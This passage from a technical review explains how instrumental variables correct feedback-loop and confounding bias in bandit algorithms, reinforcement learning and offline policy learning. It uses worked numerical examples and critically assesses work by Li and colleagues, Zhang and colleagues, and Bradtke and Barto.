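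The self-fulfilling bias is −7 at the upper fixed point, where the estimate is 10, and −15 at the lower one, where it is 2. Part of this bias would arise even if the learner never changed its policy. A learner that always used the correct cutoff of 1/15 would estimate α as 12.1, because that cutoff also excludes the youngest visitors. The learner's reactions to its own estimates account for the rest of the error, which is 2.1 at the upper fixed point and 10.1 at the lower one.

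At the upper fixed point, an estimate of 10, the learner chooses wrongly for 3% of visitors and loses 0.1% of what it could earn. The loss is small because those visitors are close to the correct cutoff and the options are worth nearly the same to them. At the lower fixed point, an estimate of 2, the learner chooses wrongly for 43% of visitors and loses 19%. The loss per visitor never shrinks in either case, so the total grows in proportion to time. After 10,000 visitors, the total is about 80 points at the upper fixed point and 14,000 at the lower one.

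Li and colleagues suggest that this could explain why seemingly similar firms differ in practices and performance for years. Their example proves that it can happen, but the example requires an extreme error. The average error varies by 19 points, while the risky option is worth between 0 and 15. They also show that a suitable error curve can produce any number of fixed points at almost any values. The theory therefore predicts little about a particular firm until someone has measured how the error varies with v, and the paper contains only simulated data.

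### When selection adds nothing

The extra bias vanishes if the average error is a straight line in v. Suppose it rises by k for each unit of v. The covariance of v and ε is then k times the variance of v in any group of visitors, whatever the cutoff:

Cov(v, ε | v > c/α̂) / Var(v | v > c/α̂) = k

The T-map is flat, so every policy leads to the same estimate, α + k. Jointly normal variables meet this condition. A learner with k = 2 would estimate 17 and stay there. It would still have the static bias and lose something on every visitor close to the cutoff, but its own choices would not add to the error.

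If the average error is curved, the final estimate can be higher or lower than the OLS estimate from all visitors. An analyst who knows only the overall correlation between v and the error cannot tell which.

### How the choice becomes correlated with the error

Let D be 1 if the learner chooses the risky option and 0 if it chooses the safe one. The observed reward is

R = c + αvD − cD + ε

If the learner chooses at random, D is unrelated to the error, and only vD is correlated with it. When the learner uses a cutoff, D depends on v, which is correlated with the error, so D becomes correlated with the error too. Li and colleagues call this endogeneity spillover.

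At the fixed point of 10, for example, the average error is −9.3 among visitors who get the safe option and 1.0 among those who get the risky one. Comparing the two groups' average rewards would therefore overstate the risky option's advantage by about 10 points.

### What random choices can and cannot repair

In the numerical example, if the learner explores by tossing a coin in 10% of rounds, the trap at 2 disappears because the youngest visitors now appear in the data on the risky option. One fixed point remains, at about 11. If the learner tosses a coin for every visitor, OLS gives 17, so the static bias remains.

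Li and colleagues conclude that more exploration in the conventional sense isn't the solution, which is right for a learner that judges the risky option on its own and takes the value of the safe one as known. But their model adds the same error to both options, so a learner could cancel it by comparing them. If the learner assigned everyone an option by coin toss and fitted one line to each option, the safe option would seem to gain 2 points per unit of v and the risky one 17. The difference is 15, the true value, and the learner needs only the difference to choose between the options. A learner that explored less would first have to reweight its data by inverse propensities. The comparison fails if the error depends on the option, for example if one banner attracts more accidental clicks than the other.

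The paper's solution is an instrument for v. Li and colleagues call it ex-ante randomisation because it varies who comes to the website, whereas exploration varies what people see there. In slides on the same work, they propose using the website's rank among search advertisements, or its promotions, as the instrument. Either should affect traffic without changing consumers' mood. A promotion that also made people keener to click would violate the exclusion restriction.

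### Why 2SLS fails when it treats each option separately

A small example shows what goes wrong with a natural use of the instrument, which is to run 2SLS separately on the rounds with the risky option and those with the safe one. The risky option is worth 3v and the safe one is worth 2. A promotion and a good mood each raise v by 1. A good mood also adds 1 point to the observed reward, and a bad mood subtracts 1. The learner already uses the correct cutoff, and the four combinations of promotion and mood are equally common among visitors.

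| Promotion | Mood | v | Option | Observed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Bad | 0 | Safe | 1 |
| No | Good | 1 | Risky | 4 |
| Yes | Bad | 1 | Risky | 2 |
| Yes | Good | 2 | Risky | 7 |

Among visitors who get the risky option, those without a promotion have a v of 1 and a reward of 4. Those with a promotion have an average v of 1.5 and reward of 4.5. Separate 2SLS divides the extra 0.5 in reward by the extra 0.5 in v and estimates α as 1, although its true value is 3. OLS on the same visitors gives 4, which is closer.

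Promotion fails as an instrument because visitors without a promotion reach the cutoff only if they are in a good mood. Promotion and mood are unrelated among all visitors, but among those who get the risky option, visitors without a promotion are in a better mood on average than those with one.

Joint 2SLS keeps all four kinds of visitor in one regression. For those who got the safe option, the learner subtracts the known value of 2 from the reward, leaving −1, and enters the risky option's v as 0. Visitors without a promotion then have an average reward of 1.5 and an average v of 0.5. Visitors with a promotion average 4.5 and 1.5. The reward therefore rises by 3 points per unit of v, which is the true value. Mood averages out because the comparison includes every visitor. This too assumes that both options have the same error.

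In general the learner knows no option's value in advance, so the joint regression needs a separate coefficient for each feature under each option. With M options and p features, that makes Mp coefficients, and Li and colleagues require at least as many instruments. Features unrelated to the error can serve as their own instruments. The learner can create others from a single outside variable, for instance by multiplying it by 1 when it is above a threshold and by 0 otherwise. This is valid if the error averages zero at every value of the variable, a stronger condition than the two being uncorrelated.

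### The three phases of IV-Bandit

Li and colleagues' algorithm, IV-Bandit, begins by choosing options at random. Visitors' moods then don't affect who gets which option, so separate 2SLS is valid and gives a first estimate of all the coefficients. Choosing at random reduces reward because it doesn't use earlier results, so the length of this phase grows only like log T, where T is the total number of rounds.

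Next, the learner chooses the option that looks best according to these estimates, without updating them. This phase collects data for the first stage of 2SLS, which predicts the features under each option from the instruments. That relationship depends on the policy, since the policy decides which visitors get which option. Because the coefficients don't change during this phase, the policy is fixed and the distribution of the data stabilizes. If the first estimates were good, the data also resemble those that the best policy would produce. The length of this phase is also of order log T.

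In the last phase, the learner updates its coefficients by joint 2SLS after every round, using all the data since the beginning of the second phase. One version, IV-Greedy, always takes the option with the highest estimated reward. Another, IV-UCB, adds the UCB bonus to that estimate.

Li and colleagues warn against starting with joint 2SLS. A poor early estimate leads to wrong choices, which distort the data used for the next estimate, and the error can persist. They prove that IV-Bandit avoids this problem. As long as its estimates are fairly accurate, the learner picks the wrong option only for visitors to whom the options are worth nearly the same. The share of such visitors depends on who comes to the website, not on the learner's history. Accurate estimates therefore keep the data close to what the best policy would generate, which keeps the next estimate accurate.

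The same observation shows that the regret of IV-Greedy grows like log T. After t rounds, the estimates and the cutoff are off by roughly 1/√t. Only visitors between the estimated and true cutoffs, a share of roughly 1/√t, get the wrong option, and each such mistake reduces the learner's reward by about 1/√t at most. The expected loss in round t is therefore proportional to 1/t, and the sum of these losses grows like log T. No algorithm can achieve a lower order of regret, even when the features are unrelated to the error.

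IV-UCB has a bound of order log² T. Its uncertainty bonus is about √(log t / t), which moves the cutoff by a similar amount, so the loss in round t is about (log t)/t. IV-UCB may still do better over a limited period. Both bounds are far below the √T of a seller who must create random price shocks and bear the resulting losses, because here the variation comes from outside.

These bounds assume that only a small share of visitors is close to the cutoff and that each banner is best for some visitors. If one banner were best for every visitor, the learner would stop collecting data on the others and could not keep estimating their coefficients.

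### Simulations of IV-Bandit

Li and colleagues tested the algorithm with two options and three features, one of them endogenous. They built nine instruments from one outside variable and one harmless feature. They ran each method 1,000 times, with 20,000 rounds per run, and the first 50 rounds were random. The results below are for the endogenous feature's effect under the first option. The true effect is 4.

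| Method | Average error | Standard deviation | 95% intervals that contain the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| IV-Greedy | 0.009 | 0.112 | 96.1% |
| IV-UCB | 0.004 | 0.079 | 95.8% |
| Separate 2SLS with UCB | −0.566 | 0.028 | 0% |
| OLS with UCB | 0.680 | 0.016 | 0% |
| 2SLS on the random rounds only | −0.116 | 1.177 | 91.3% |

The results from separate 2SLS and OLS varied the least but were wrong every time. For the first option's constant term, separate 2SLS was off by 2.6, three times as much as OLS. The last method, which stopped learning after the random phase, had a small bias, but its estimates varied about ten times as much as those of IV-Greedy.

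Li and colleagues prove that the IV-Greedy and IV-UCB estimates approach a normal distribution as the sample grows, which makes their confidence intervals reliable. Estimates from other adaptive experiments often lack this property. In the simulations, average regret also grew as predicted. A straight line in log t explained 99% of its variation for IV-Greedy, and one in log² t explained 88% for IV-UCB. These results support the theory only under its own assumptions, because the instrument was valid by construction. A later version, *Dynamic Selection in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Li, Luo and Zhang, 2023), keeps the instrumental-variable approach and the logarithmic regret.

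### Choosing by the instrument: ε-BanditIV

Other researchers have combined instruments with bandits under different assumptions. Zhang, Chen and Singh (2022), in *Causal Bandits*, consider a platform that recommends products whose prices the sellers set. Sellers may charge more for a product when they expect strong demand, so the price is correlated with demand that the platform can't see. Each product has its own features and its own instruments, but the effect of a feature on the reward is the same for all products. The learner therefore estimates only one set of coefficients and needs only as many instruments as there are features.

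The ε-BanditIV algorithm estimates how the instruments affect the features and how the features affect the reward, keeping a range of plausible values for each relationship. In most rounds it picks the product that would give the highest reward if the most favourable plausible values were true. With a small probability ε, it picks a product at random.

The algorithm makes this choice from the instruments alone, before it receives the actual features. If the instrument is a product's production cost, the platform ranks products by the price that the cost predicts. Sellers who raise their price because they expect high demand don't change the ranking, so the choice can't become correlated with hidden demand in the way that Li and colleagues describe. But the platform also ignores bargains, products that are cheaper than their cost suggests. The regret doesn't include this loss, because Zhang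 and colleagues compare their learner with one that has the true coefficients but also chooses from the instruments alone.

Regret measured this way grows at most like k√T, apart from logarithmic factors, where k is the number of instruments. This bound holds even without the random choices. The random choices make the estimates converge to the true values and follow a normal distribution, and they have to be rare enough to add little regret. Zhang and colleagues suggest choosing at random with probability √(log t / t) in round t, which is 8% in round 1,000 and 3% in round 10,000. In 1,000 simulated runs, about 94% to 95% of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value.

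They compared the method with OFUL, a standard UCB algorithm for linear rewards, and with Thompson sampling, which chooses each option with the probability that it is the best. In simulations with 50 options and 2,000 rounds, the versions with instruments had lower regret and more accurate estimates. The advantage grew as the endogeneity became stronger. The version without random choices had lower regret than ε-BanditIV but less accurate estimates.

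### A test with advertising auctions

Zhang and colleagues also applied the algorithm to advertising auctions, in which an advertiser bids for each chance to show an advertisement on a web page. The advertiser wants to know how much revenue the advertisement brings in, but shows it only after winning an auction. Rivals may bid more when consumers are keen to buy, in which case the advertiser tends to lose when its revenue would be high even without the advertisement. Comparing revenue after won and lost auctions would then make the advertisement look less effective than it is.

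The test ran for 2,000 rounds on records of telecom advertisements from iPinYou, a Chinese bidding platform. When endogeneity was moderate or strong, the final estimates from OFUL and Thompson sampling were more than three times as far from the true values as those from the methods that used instruments. When it was weak, they were about 2.7 times as far. The methods that used instruments also had much lower regret.

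The bids and prices were real, but Zhang and colleagues simulated the instrument and set the strength of the endogeneity themselves. They mention political advertising as a possible real instrument, since it takes up space that commercial advertisers would otherwise win. The test can't show whether political advertising is unrelated to what consumers want to buy during an election campaign. Zhang (2025), in *Causal Inference and Decision Making on Digital Platforms*, keeps the same regret bound and adds simulations based on the prices of iOS apps.

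### Online 2SLS and its use in a bandit

*Stochastic Online Instrumental Variable Regression* (Della Vecchia and Basu, 2023) begins with a learner that doesn't influence its data. An analyst receives food prices and sales day by day and estimates that a one-unit price increase lowers sales by one unit. After a festival raises both prices and sales, the estimated drop shrinks to half a unit. The analyst gets an estimated drop of 1.01 units when using ingredient cost as an instrument.

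Online 2SLS repeats both stages of the regression as each observation arrives. Most 2SLS theory describes the limit of unlimited data, but Della Vecchia and Basu prove bounds that hold for any finite number of observations, even when the noise can be arbitrarily large. The total error of the estimated coefficients over T rounds grows at most like log² T.

The predictions are a different matter. Their total loss, compared with predictions from the true coefficients, can grow like √T if the features are endogenous. Let b be the current error of the coefficient, x the feature and η the noise. The difference between the two squared prediction errors is

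(bx)² − 2bxη

The error b shrinks roughly like 1/√t, so the sum of the first term grows only logarithmically. If x and η are unrelated, the second term averages out. If they are correlated, its mean is proportional to b, so its sum grows like √T. With this correlation, OLS can also predict sales better than the true coefficients do, because a high price is also a sign of a festival. But a restaurant needs the true coefficients to predict what will happen if it changes the price.

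Della Vecchia and Basu build online two-stage least squares (2SLS) into the bandit algorithm OFUL to get OFUL-IV. Its regret over T rounds grows at most like √(mkT) log T, where m is the number of features and k the number of instruments. In their experiments with endogenous data, OFUL-IV had lower regret than OFUL.

The analysis requires the instruments to be independent of the noise. When the analyst observes the data without influencing it, this depends only on the choice of instrument. In a bandit, the instruments must also be independent of the noise among the options the learner picks. The example of the four kinds of visitor shows that a good instrument can lose this independence when the learner's choice depends on an endogenous feature.

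IV-Bandit's log T bound doesn't show that it is better than the two later methods, because the bound requires a fixed set of options and few visitors close to the cutoff. The later methods' √T bounds require neither, so they also cover cases in which the best options are almost equally good round after round and the learner takes much longer to tell them apart.

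## Instrumental variables inside reinforcement learning, 1996 to 2026

Reinforcement learning first used instruments to correct a bias that arises even when every reward is accurate. In a Markov decision process, chance partly determines the next state, and this randomness biases a least-squares estimate. Bradtke and Barto (1996), in *Linear Least-Squares Algorithms for Temporal Difference Learning*, removed the bias with an instrument that the learner already has.

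### Noise from random transitions

Their learner follows one fixed policy and estimates the value of each situation, meaning the expected discounted sum of rewards from then on. Suppose a delivery platform has either 1,000 or 3,000 users each month, with both equally likely regardless of earlier months. It earns 0 in a month with 1,000 users and 2 in a month with 3,000, and its discount factor is 0.5. A month with 1,000 users is then worth 1, and a month with 3,000 is worth 3. The value can be written as θx, where x is the number of users in thousands and the true θ is 1.

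The platform has to find θ from its records. A month's value is its reward r plus half the expected value of the next month, so on average

r = θ(x − 0.5x′)

where x′ is the next month's number of users. The four possible pairs of months are equally common.

| Users this month (x) | Users next month (x′) | x − 0.5x′ | Reward (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.5 | 2 |
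| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 |

Fitting a line through zero to the last two columns gives a θ of 0.89. The right explanatory variable would use the expected number of users next month, which is always 2. The actual number is 1 or 3, so the recorded variable is 0.5 too high or too low. Like the clerks' random mistakes in recording bonuses, this error pulls the estimate towards zero.

This month's number of users, x, works as an instrument because it is related to x − 0.5x′ but not to the surprise in next month's number, which averages zero after both kinds of month. If the platform multiplies the last two columns by x, sums each, and divides the sum for the reward by the sum for the explanatory variable, it gets 12/12 = 1.

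Bradtke and Barto call the general method least-squares temporal-difference learning. For a list φ of features that describe a situation, the estimate is

θ = [Σ φₜ(φₜ − γφₜ₊₁)ᵀ]⁻¹ Σ φₜrₜ

Bradtke and Barto proved in 1996 that least-squares temporal-difference learning converges to the true values with probability one if the process keeps returning to every situation and the features are rich enough to tell all situations apart. They compared a step-by-step version with an older method whose step sizes the user has to tune. On a random process with five situations, the new method brought the average error below 0.01 at least twice as fast at every noise level. With fifty situations, the older method never reached that error with any settings they tried.

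The 1996 method evaluates a fixed policy. Boyan (2002), in *Technical Update*, extended it to a wider family of temporal-difference methods, and Lagoudakis and Parr (2003) built on it to search for better policies. Besides the instrumental-variable interpretation, Ciosek (2013), in *Properties of the Least Squares Temporal Difference learning algorithm*, derives the method as a projection and as the limit of repeated small updates. *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) treats instrumental-variable regression and value-function fitting as two cases of one problem, in which one optimisation contains another.

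None of this helps if the recorded rewards are wrong. Suppose customers rate the platform 1 point too high in busy months, so it records a reward of 3 instead of 2. The instrument x then gives a θ of 1.5, which is correct for the recorded rewards but not for the true ones. The rating error varies with the number of users, so x no longer satisfies exclusion.

### From Q-learning to IV-Q-learning

In the paper that introduced the delivery platform, Li and colleagues put an instrument from outside into Q-learning, a standard method for learning the value of each action in each situation. The learner describes a situation S and an action A by features φ(S, A), such as the number of users, the bonus, their squares and their product. It estimates the Q-function as φ(S, A)·θ, the sum of the features weighted by the coefficients θ. After each observation it computes a surprise:

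surprise = R + γ max φ(S′, a′)·θ − φ(S, A)·θ

This is the observed reward R plus the discounted value of the best action a′ in the next situation S′, minus the value that the learner had expected. The learner then moves its coefficients a small step of size α:

θ ← θ + α × surprise × φ(S, A)

The coefficients settle where these steps average zero, which gives the moment condition

E[surprise × φ(S, A)] = 0

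OLS satisfies a condition of the same form, with the residual in place of the surprise. Ordinary Q-learning multiplies the surprise by the current features in its update, so it also uses Bradtke and Barto's instrument, and random transitions don't bias it. But if the observed reward is the true reward plus an error ε, the left side of the condition gains an extra term, E[ε φ(S, A)]. If the error is correlated with the features, this term isn't zero, and the coefficients settle at wrong values that offset it.

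IV-Q-learning replaces the features in the update with the part of them that a list of instruments Z predicts. A matrix W holds the first-stage coefficients. The learner runs both stages at once, with a separate step size for each:

W ← W + α₁ [φ(S, A) − WZ] Zᵀ

θ ← θ + α₂ × surprise × WZ

The extra term is now W E[εZ], which is zero if the instruments are unrelated to the error. With a discount factor of 0, ordinary Q-learning computes OLS in small steps, and IV-Q-learning does the same for 2SLS.

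### IV-actor-critic and the loop

In the version of IV-Q-learning that Li and colleagues analyse, a fixed policy collects all the data. The estimates never affect the data, so there is no feedback loop, and the instrument removes only the static bias under that policy. Reinforcement bias is the additional error that arises when a learner changes its policy in response to biased estimates, as when the delivery platform raises bonuses because inflated scores made them look good. Studying this bias requires a learner whose estimates change the policy that collects its data.

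IV-actor-critic does so by dividing the work in two. The critic estimates the Q-function of the current policy, using the same first stage and a similar update. Its surprise contains the value of the action that the policy actually takes next, A′, instead of the maximum:

c ← c + α₃ [R + γ φ(S′, A′)·c − φ(S, A)·c] WZ

The actor chooses actions at random from a policy π with parameters p, and changes the parameters in the direction that makes highly valued actions more likely:

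p ← p + α₄ (φ(S, A)·c) ∇ ln π(A | S)

Here ∇ ln π(A | S) is the direction of change in p that most rapidly raises the probability of the action just taken. The new policy generates the next data, so the critic's estimates affect the data the critic will learn from. The actor needs no separate instrument because it receives the reward only through the critic.

The critic has to learn faster than the actor, or the actor will follow outdated values. Most theory ensures this by shrinking the actor's steps faster, which eventually slows one of the two. Li and colleagues shrink both sets of steps at the same rate but make the critic's a large multiple of the actor's, ten times in their simulations. The actor and critic then both reach the usual precision of 1/√T after T observations.

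### Conditions on the instruments

Relevance requires more than in the simple regression. The instruments must move every feature, and every combination of features, that the Q-function contains:

φ(S, A) = WZ + η

where W has full rank and the remainder η is unrelated to Z. There must be at least as many instruments as features. For IV-actor-critic, the instruments also have to stay informative under every policy the actor might try, and W has to be the same under all of them. That is a strong assumption, and it doesn't hold in IV-Bandit, where the first stage depends on the policy.

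Exclusion again means that the instruments are unrelated to the error, or E[εZ] = 0. Li and colleagues state a stronger condition, that εZ averages zero for every combination of situation and action. Their simulations include the constant 1 among the instruments, so taken literally, this condition would make the error itself average zero for every combination, leaving no bias to correct. The correction only requires εZ to average zero overall.

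A third condition arises because the surprise contains the next situation. Given the current situation and action, the instrument must have no further influence on what comes next:

S′ ⊥ Z | (S, A)

Suppose the districts that win head office's lottery also get a mention in the newspaper, which brings in new users worth 1 point after discounting. Winners pay 2 euros more in bonuses, so the learner would wrongly attribute half a point to each euro of bonus. To rule out this error, the lottery must affect the next state only through the bonus. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives this as the exclusion restriction for decision processes with hidden influences on the transitions, the problem that *Instrumental Variable Value Iteration for Causal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liao et al.) addresses. When the rewards are biased, the learner needs both this restriction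 and the one on rewards.

Li and colleagues suggest using past situations and actions as instruments, provided the shocks to the process are independent over time. These instruments weaken quickly as the lag grows. If 40% of a deviation carries over from one month to the next, the correlation between past and present values is 0.4 at a lag of one month and about 0.06 at three. Adding many such lags can bring back bias, as weak instruments do in ordinary 2SLS.

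### The limit on the discount factor

IV-Q-learning has a further condition that involves γ. Let d be the current error in the coefficients. Li and colleagues require that for every possible d

γ² E[max (φ(S′, a′)·d)²] < E[(WZ·d)²]

with a small margin. The left side measures how far the error distorts the discounted value of the next situation, at the action where the distortion is largest. The right side measures how much of the error in the current value the instruments can reveal. If the left side is larger, an update may add more error through its target than it removes.

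The maximum is at least as large as the value at the action taken, and in the long run the next situation has the same distribution as the current one. The condition can therefore hold only if the instruments explain more than a fraction γ² of the average square of every combination of features. With a discount factor γ of 0.85 that fraction is 72%, and with 0.95 it is 90%. Few instruments are that strong. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the condition may limit the use of IV-Q-learning in practical economic problems.

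IV-actor-critic has no such limit, but it assumes that the average update from any policy in the allowed region leads back towards the best one. This rules out more than one fixed point, so the theory doesn't cover a learner like the website that chose banners unless someone already knows which region to search.

### What the central limit theorem provides

Under these conditions, the estimates approach a normal distribution around the true values, so the learner can compute confidence intervals for the best policy itself. Most earlier work on adaptively collected data gives intervals only for the value of a given policy. The uniqueness assumption is needed here too, because convergence to a single normal distribution isn't guaranteed in cases like Guo and Xu's, which have two possible final policies.

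The precision depends on how fast the step sizes shrink. If they shrink like k^(−δ), where k counts the updates and 1/2 < δ ≤ 1, the error after T observations is of order T^(−δ/2). With 10,000 observations, that is about 0.01 for δ = 1 and 0.03 for δ = 0.75. But steps proportional to 1/k must start out large enough. If the T-map has a slope of 0.9, averaging reduces the error only like n^(−0.1), and multiplying every step by 20 would change this rate to n^(−2). Li and colleagues require an exponent above 2 when δ = 1.

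Dependence over time widens the intervals. The variance contains not only the variance of a single update but also its covariance with all earlier and later ones. If updates have a correlation of ρ from one period to the next, ρ² over two periods and so on, the variance grows by the factor

1 + 2ρ + 2ρ² + … = (1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)

A correlation of 0.5 triples the amount of data a learner needs for the same precision. A correlation of 0.9, which could arise if customers stay in a generous mood for many months, multiplies it by 19. Li and colleagues see this as one reason why long-term strategies are so hard to learn, and they recommend more exploration where the dependence is strong.

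A related result bounds the probability that a learner will stray after coming close to the truth. With step sizes proportional to 1/k, the probability that the estimates leave a band whose width shrinks like k^(−1/4) at any update from k₀ onwards falls roughly like 1/√k₀.

### Simulations

Li and colleagues tested the methods on a process in which the situation s follows

s′ = 0.5 + 0.4s + 0.2a + noise

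and the true reward for action a is sa − a². The action is the sum of two parts, a₁ and a₂. The first varies randomly around the level that the policy prescribes, and the second is pure noise with mean zero. The observed reward contains an additional 0.8a₂². The learner sees a₁ and uses it as the instrument, together with its square and its product with s.

With a discount factor of 0.85, the best policy is 0.048 + 0.527s. The learner started from 0.6s, which is close to this policy, in one case and from 0.8s in the other. IV-Q-learning kept the starting policy throughout, while IV-actor-critic improved it. A third method estimated the reward by 2SLS and then evaluated other policies by inverse propensity weighting. The table gives the root mean square error of the estimated best action at s = 1 (the correct action is 0.575) and the share of 95% confidence intervals that contained the true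 value at s = 0.5, 1 and 1.5.

| Method | Error, start at 0.6s | Coverage, start at 0.6s | Error, start at 0.8s | Coverage, start at 0.8s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IV-Q-learning | 0.017 | 98% to 99% | 0.037 | 94% to 97% |
| IV-actor-critic | 0.026 | 91% to 97% | 0.026 | 93% to 97% |
| 2SLS with weighting | 0.080 | 65% to 77% | 0.092 | 71% to 98% |

Weighting did badly because each weight is a product of probability ratios over several periods, and such products vary greatly. Weighting also took about 100 times as long to compute.

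The other two methods differed more when future rewards had more weight. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a start at 0.8s, the intervals from IV-Q-learning contained the true value only 65% to 74% of the time, compared with about 95% to 97% for IV-actor-critic. A learner that keeps a poor policy collects little data on the results of a good one, and IV-actor-critic avoids this by moving towards the good policy.

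IV-Q-learning performed better at a discount factor of 0.85 than its theory guarantees. The theory's condition for convergence can't hold at discount factors above √0.5, or about 0.71, because the instrument accounts for only half of the variance in the random part of the action. This condition is sufficient for convergence but not always necessary. Li and colleagues report that without a preliminary rescaling of the updates, the method would have needed about 400,000 observations to converge, compared with the 10,000 they used.

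### When the action causes the error

The simulated error differs from the one in the bonus example. There, riders coax more out of customers as the bonus rises. Suppose that this makes the error β times the square of the bonus. The learner also has to include the square of the bonus among its features, since otherwise the best bonus would be infinite or zero. Relevance then requires at least one instrument to vary with that square, so that

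Cov(Z, ε) = β Cov(Z, A²) ≠ 0

No instrument can satisfy both conditions. The same holds for any error that the features can express, because any change in those features also changes the error.

Changing the simulated error from 0.8a₂² to 0.8a², which uses the square of the whole action, shows the size of the problem. The observed reward is then sa − 0.2a² on average. A learner that maximizes only the current reward should choose 0.5s, but the observed rewards are highest on average at 2.5s, five times as much. Ordinary Q-learning, IV-Q-learning and IV-actor-critic would all make this mistake.

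A platform can avoid this problem if it knows more about the misreporting, for example what bonuses cost and that coaxing follows the square of the bonus. It can then include the square in its regression to account for the coaxing, and use only the coefficient of sa, where s is now the number of users and a the bonus. The bonuses must not follow the number of users exactly, or the two terms will be collinear, like the heater's temperature and power. Head office's lots would provide that variation, but OLS is then enough without an instrument.

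In the simulation, exclusion holds because only a₂ causes the error. It would hold on a real platform if local managers topped up the official bonus and, when they did so, also pressed riders for good ratings. It would fail if riders were simply responding to the money, since a euro from head office is worth as much to them as a euro from the local manager.

The design also contains no lasting reinforcement bias to remove. The noise a₂ has a variance of 0.08 under every policy, so the error adds 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.064 to the average reward whatever the learner does, and the ranking of policies stays the same. An ordinary actor-critic without any instrument would find the best policy here. Ordinary Q-learning does go wrong if its data come from a poor fixed policy. For a learner that cares only about the current reward and collects its data under a policy of ks, the estimated best policy is T(k)s,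 where

T(k) = 0.625 − 0.25k

Starting from 0.8s, the learner would choose 0.425s instead of 0.5s. If it adopted this policy and kept relearning, it would choose 0.519s, then 0.495s, and converge to 0.5s. The slope of the T-map is −0.25, so the loop corrects the error by itself. Li and colleagues compared only methods that use instruments, so their results show that these methods estimate well, but not that the instrument is what eliminates the bias once the policy adapts.

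Instruments are better suited to cases where the disturbance enters the action from outside. *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (2026) studies people whose responses depend on both an incentive and random noise. Their responses are therefore correlated with the noise, which biases least squares. The paper proposes an estimator, modelled on instrumental variables, that takes three samples in each round. Repeated sampling helps because the noise differs between samples, but it would not help with coaxed ratings, which would be the same each time.

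### An application to share buybacks

Li and colleagues also applied IV-Q-learning to companies that buy back their own shares. If analysts forecast earnings of 3.00 dollars per share, a company about to report 2.99 dollars can reach the forecast by buying back about 0.3% of its shares. Almeida, Fos and Kronlund (2016), in *The real effects of share repurchases*, found that companies that would otherwise just miss the forecast are much more likely to do this than companies that just beat it. Whether a company's earnings are one cent above or below the forecast is largely luck, so a narrow miss before any buyback can serve as an instrument.

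In the application, the situation is the company's earnings per share and the action is the amount of the buyback as a fraction of its market value. The true reward is the value the company creates in the period, which nobody records. The observed reward is the abnormal return on the shares over five days around the earnings announcement. The sample covers 5,666 buybacks by 1,195 American companies from 1996 to 2020.

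The estimated best policy is to buy back about 3% to 4% of market value, regardless of earnings. On average, the companies bought back 1.5%, compared with an estimated optimum of 3.4%. Companies that had done more buybacks were closer to the optimum, while older companies were further from it.

There are several reasons to doubt that companies should double their buybacks. In a simplified single-period regression, the first-stage F-statistic is 12.19. Li and colleagues conclude that the instruments aren't weak, which is right by the old threshold but not by the stricter ones that Henningsen and colleagues give.

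A narrow miss is also a yes-or-no variable. It can show what an additional buyback is worth on average, but the best amount depends on when further purchases stop adding value. Finding that point requires the coefficient of the squared action. To estimate it, Li and colleagues multiply the narrow miss by earnings per share and by its square. This works only if a narrow miss changes buyback sizes differently at different levels of earnings, which the F-statistic doesn't test.

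Because the instrument is determined by luck, it is independent of hidden causes, but it can still affect the reward directly. The reward is the market's reaction to an earnings announcement, and the instrument is a fact about the same earnings. Investors who notice that a company needed a buyback to reach its forecast may value its shares less for that reason alone.

The condition on the next situation is also doubtful. Almeida, Fos and Kronlund (2015), an earlier version of the paper that introduced the instrument, attributes later cuts in employment and research to the buybacks. *Innovation under Pressure* uses the same gap between near misses and near hits to study how pressure to meet earnings targets affects later innovation. If managers under pressure also cut research directly, the narrow miss affects next year's situation in ways other than through the buyback.

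The estimate applies mainly to companies that respond to a narrow miss. According to a summary by Almeida and colleagues, also titled *The Real Effects of Share Repurchases*, the jump in buybacks is much weaker or absent among companies that are short of funds and those that don't mention earnings per share in their proxy statements. The results therefore offer little guidance for either group.

Li and colleagues use the term "reinforcement bias" for the gap between companies' actual buybacks and the estimated best ones. To show that the gap is reinforcement bias, they would need evidence that managers had learned from biased returns and adjusted their buybacks in response. Taxes, a lack of cash or managers' private interests could produce the same gap. Experienced companies are closer to the optimum, which doesn't suggest a growing error, though the regressions behind this finding explain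 only 1% to 2% of the variation in the gap's size.

The most serious objection, as with the bonuses, is that the error in the observed reward may depend on the action itself. Almeida and colleagues found that buybacks meant to raise earnings per share are associated with lower investment, fewer jobs and less cash. If share prices rise with the size of a buyback but don't fully reflect what the company gives up, a narrow miss changes both the buyback and the error, and the recommended 3% to 4% is too high.

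## Learning from records of earlier confounded decisions, 2021 to 2026

The buyback study had to rely on old records because researchers can't tell companies when to buy their own shares. Hospitals often have to rely on old records too, because experimenting on new patients may be dangerous or unethical. But the doctors who chose the treatments knew things about their patients that nobody wrote down. Learning from a fixed set of records is called offline reinforcement learning. An unrecorded factor that affected both the decision and what happened next is called a hidden confounder.

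### How old records mislead the next policy

Suppose half of a hospital's patients are frail and half are robust. Without treatment, 20% of frail patients and 70% of robust patients recover. Treatment raises both rates by 20 percentage points. Doctors can see who is frail, and they treat 80% of frail patients and 20% of robust patients. The records don't include frailty.

In the records, 50% of treated patients and 60% of untreated patients recover, because most of the treated patients were frail. A learner that uses this difference as its estimate of the treatment's effect concludes that the treatment does harm and recommends it for nobody. Only 45% of patients then recover, compared with 55% under the doctors' decisions and 65% if everyone were treated.

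In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee describe this as the difference between seeing and doing. The records show how patients fared when doctors chose to treat them, but the hospital needs to know how patients would fare if it treated them regardless of what the doctors saw.

The error can grow in the next round if the doctors follow the advice for robust patients but still treat 80% of the frail ones. The new records then show recovery rates of 40% with treatment and 62% without, so the apparent harm rises from 10 to 22 points. If the doctors follow the advice for all patients, there are no new records of treated patients to correct it. Inverse propensity weighting doesn't help, because the probability of treatment depended on frailty.

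### Recovering the transitions with an instrument

Suppose half of the patients live near the clinic that offers the treatment, and distance is unrelated to frailty. Doctors treat 90% of frail patients and 30% of robust patients who live nearby, but only 70% of frail patients and 10% of robust patients who live far away. Of all nearby patients, 60% get the treatment and 57% recover. Of all distant patients, 40% get the treatment and 53% recover.

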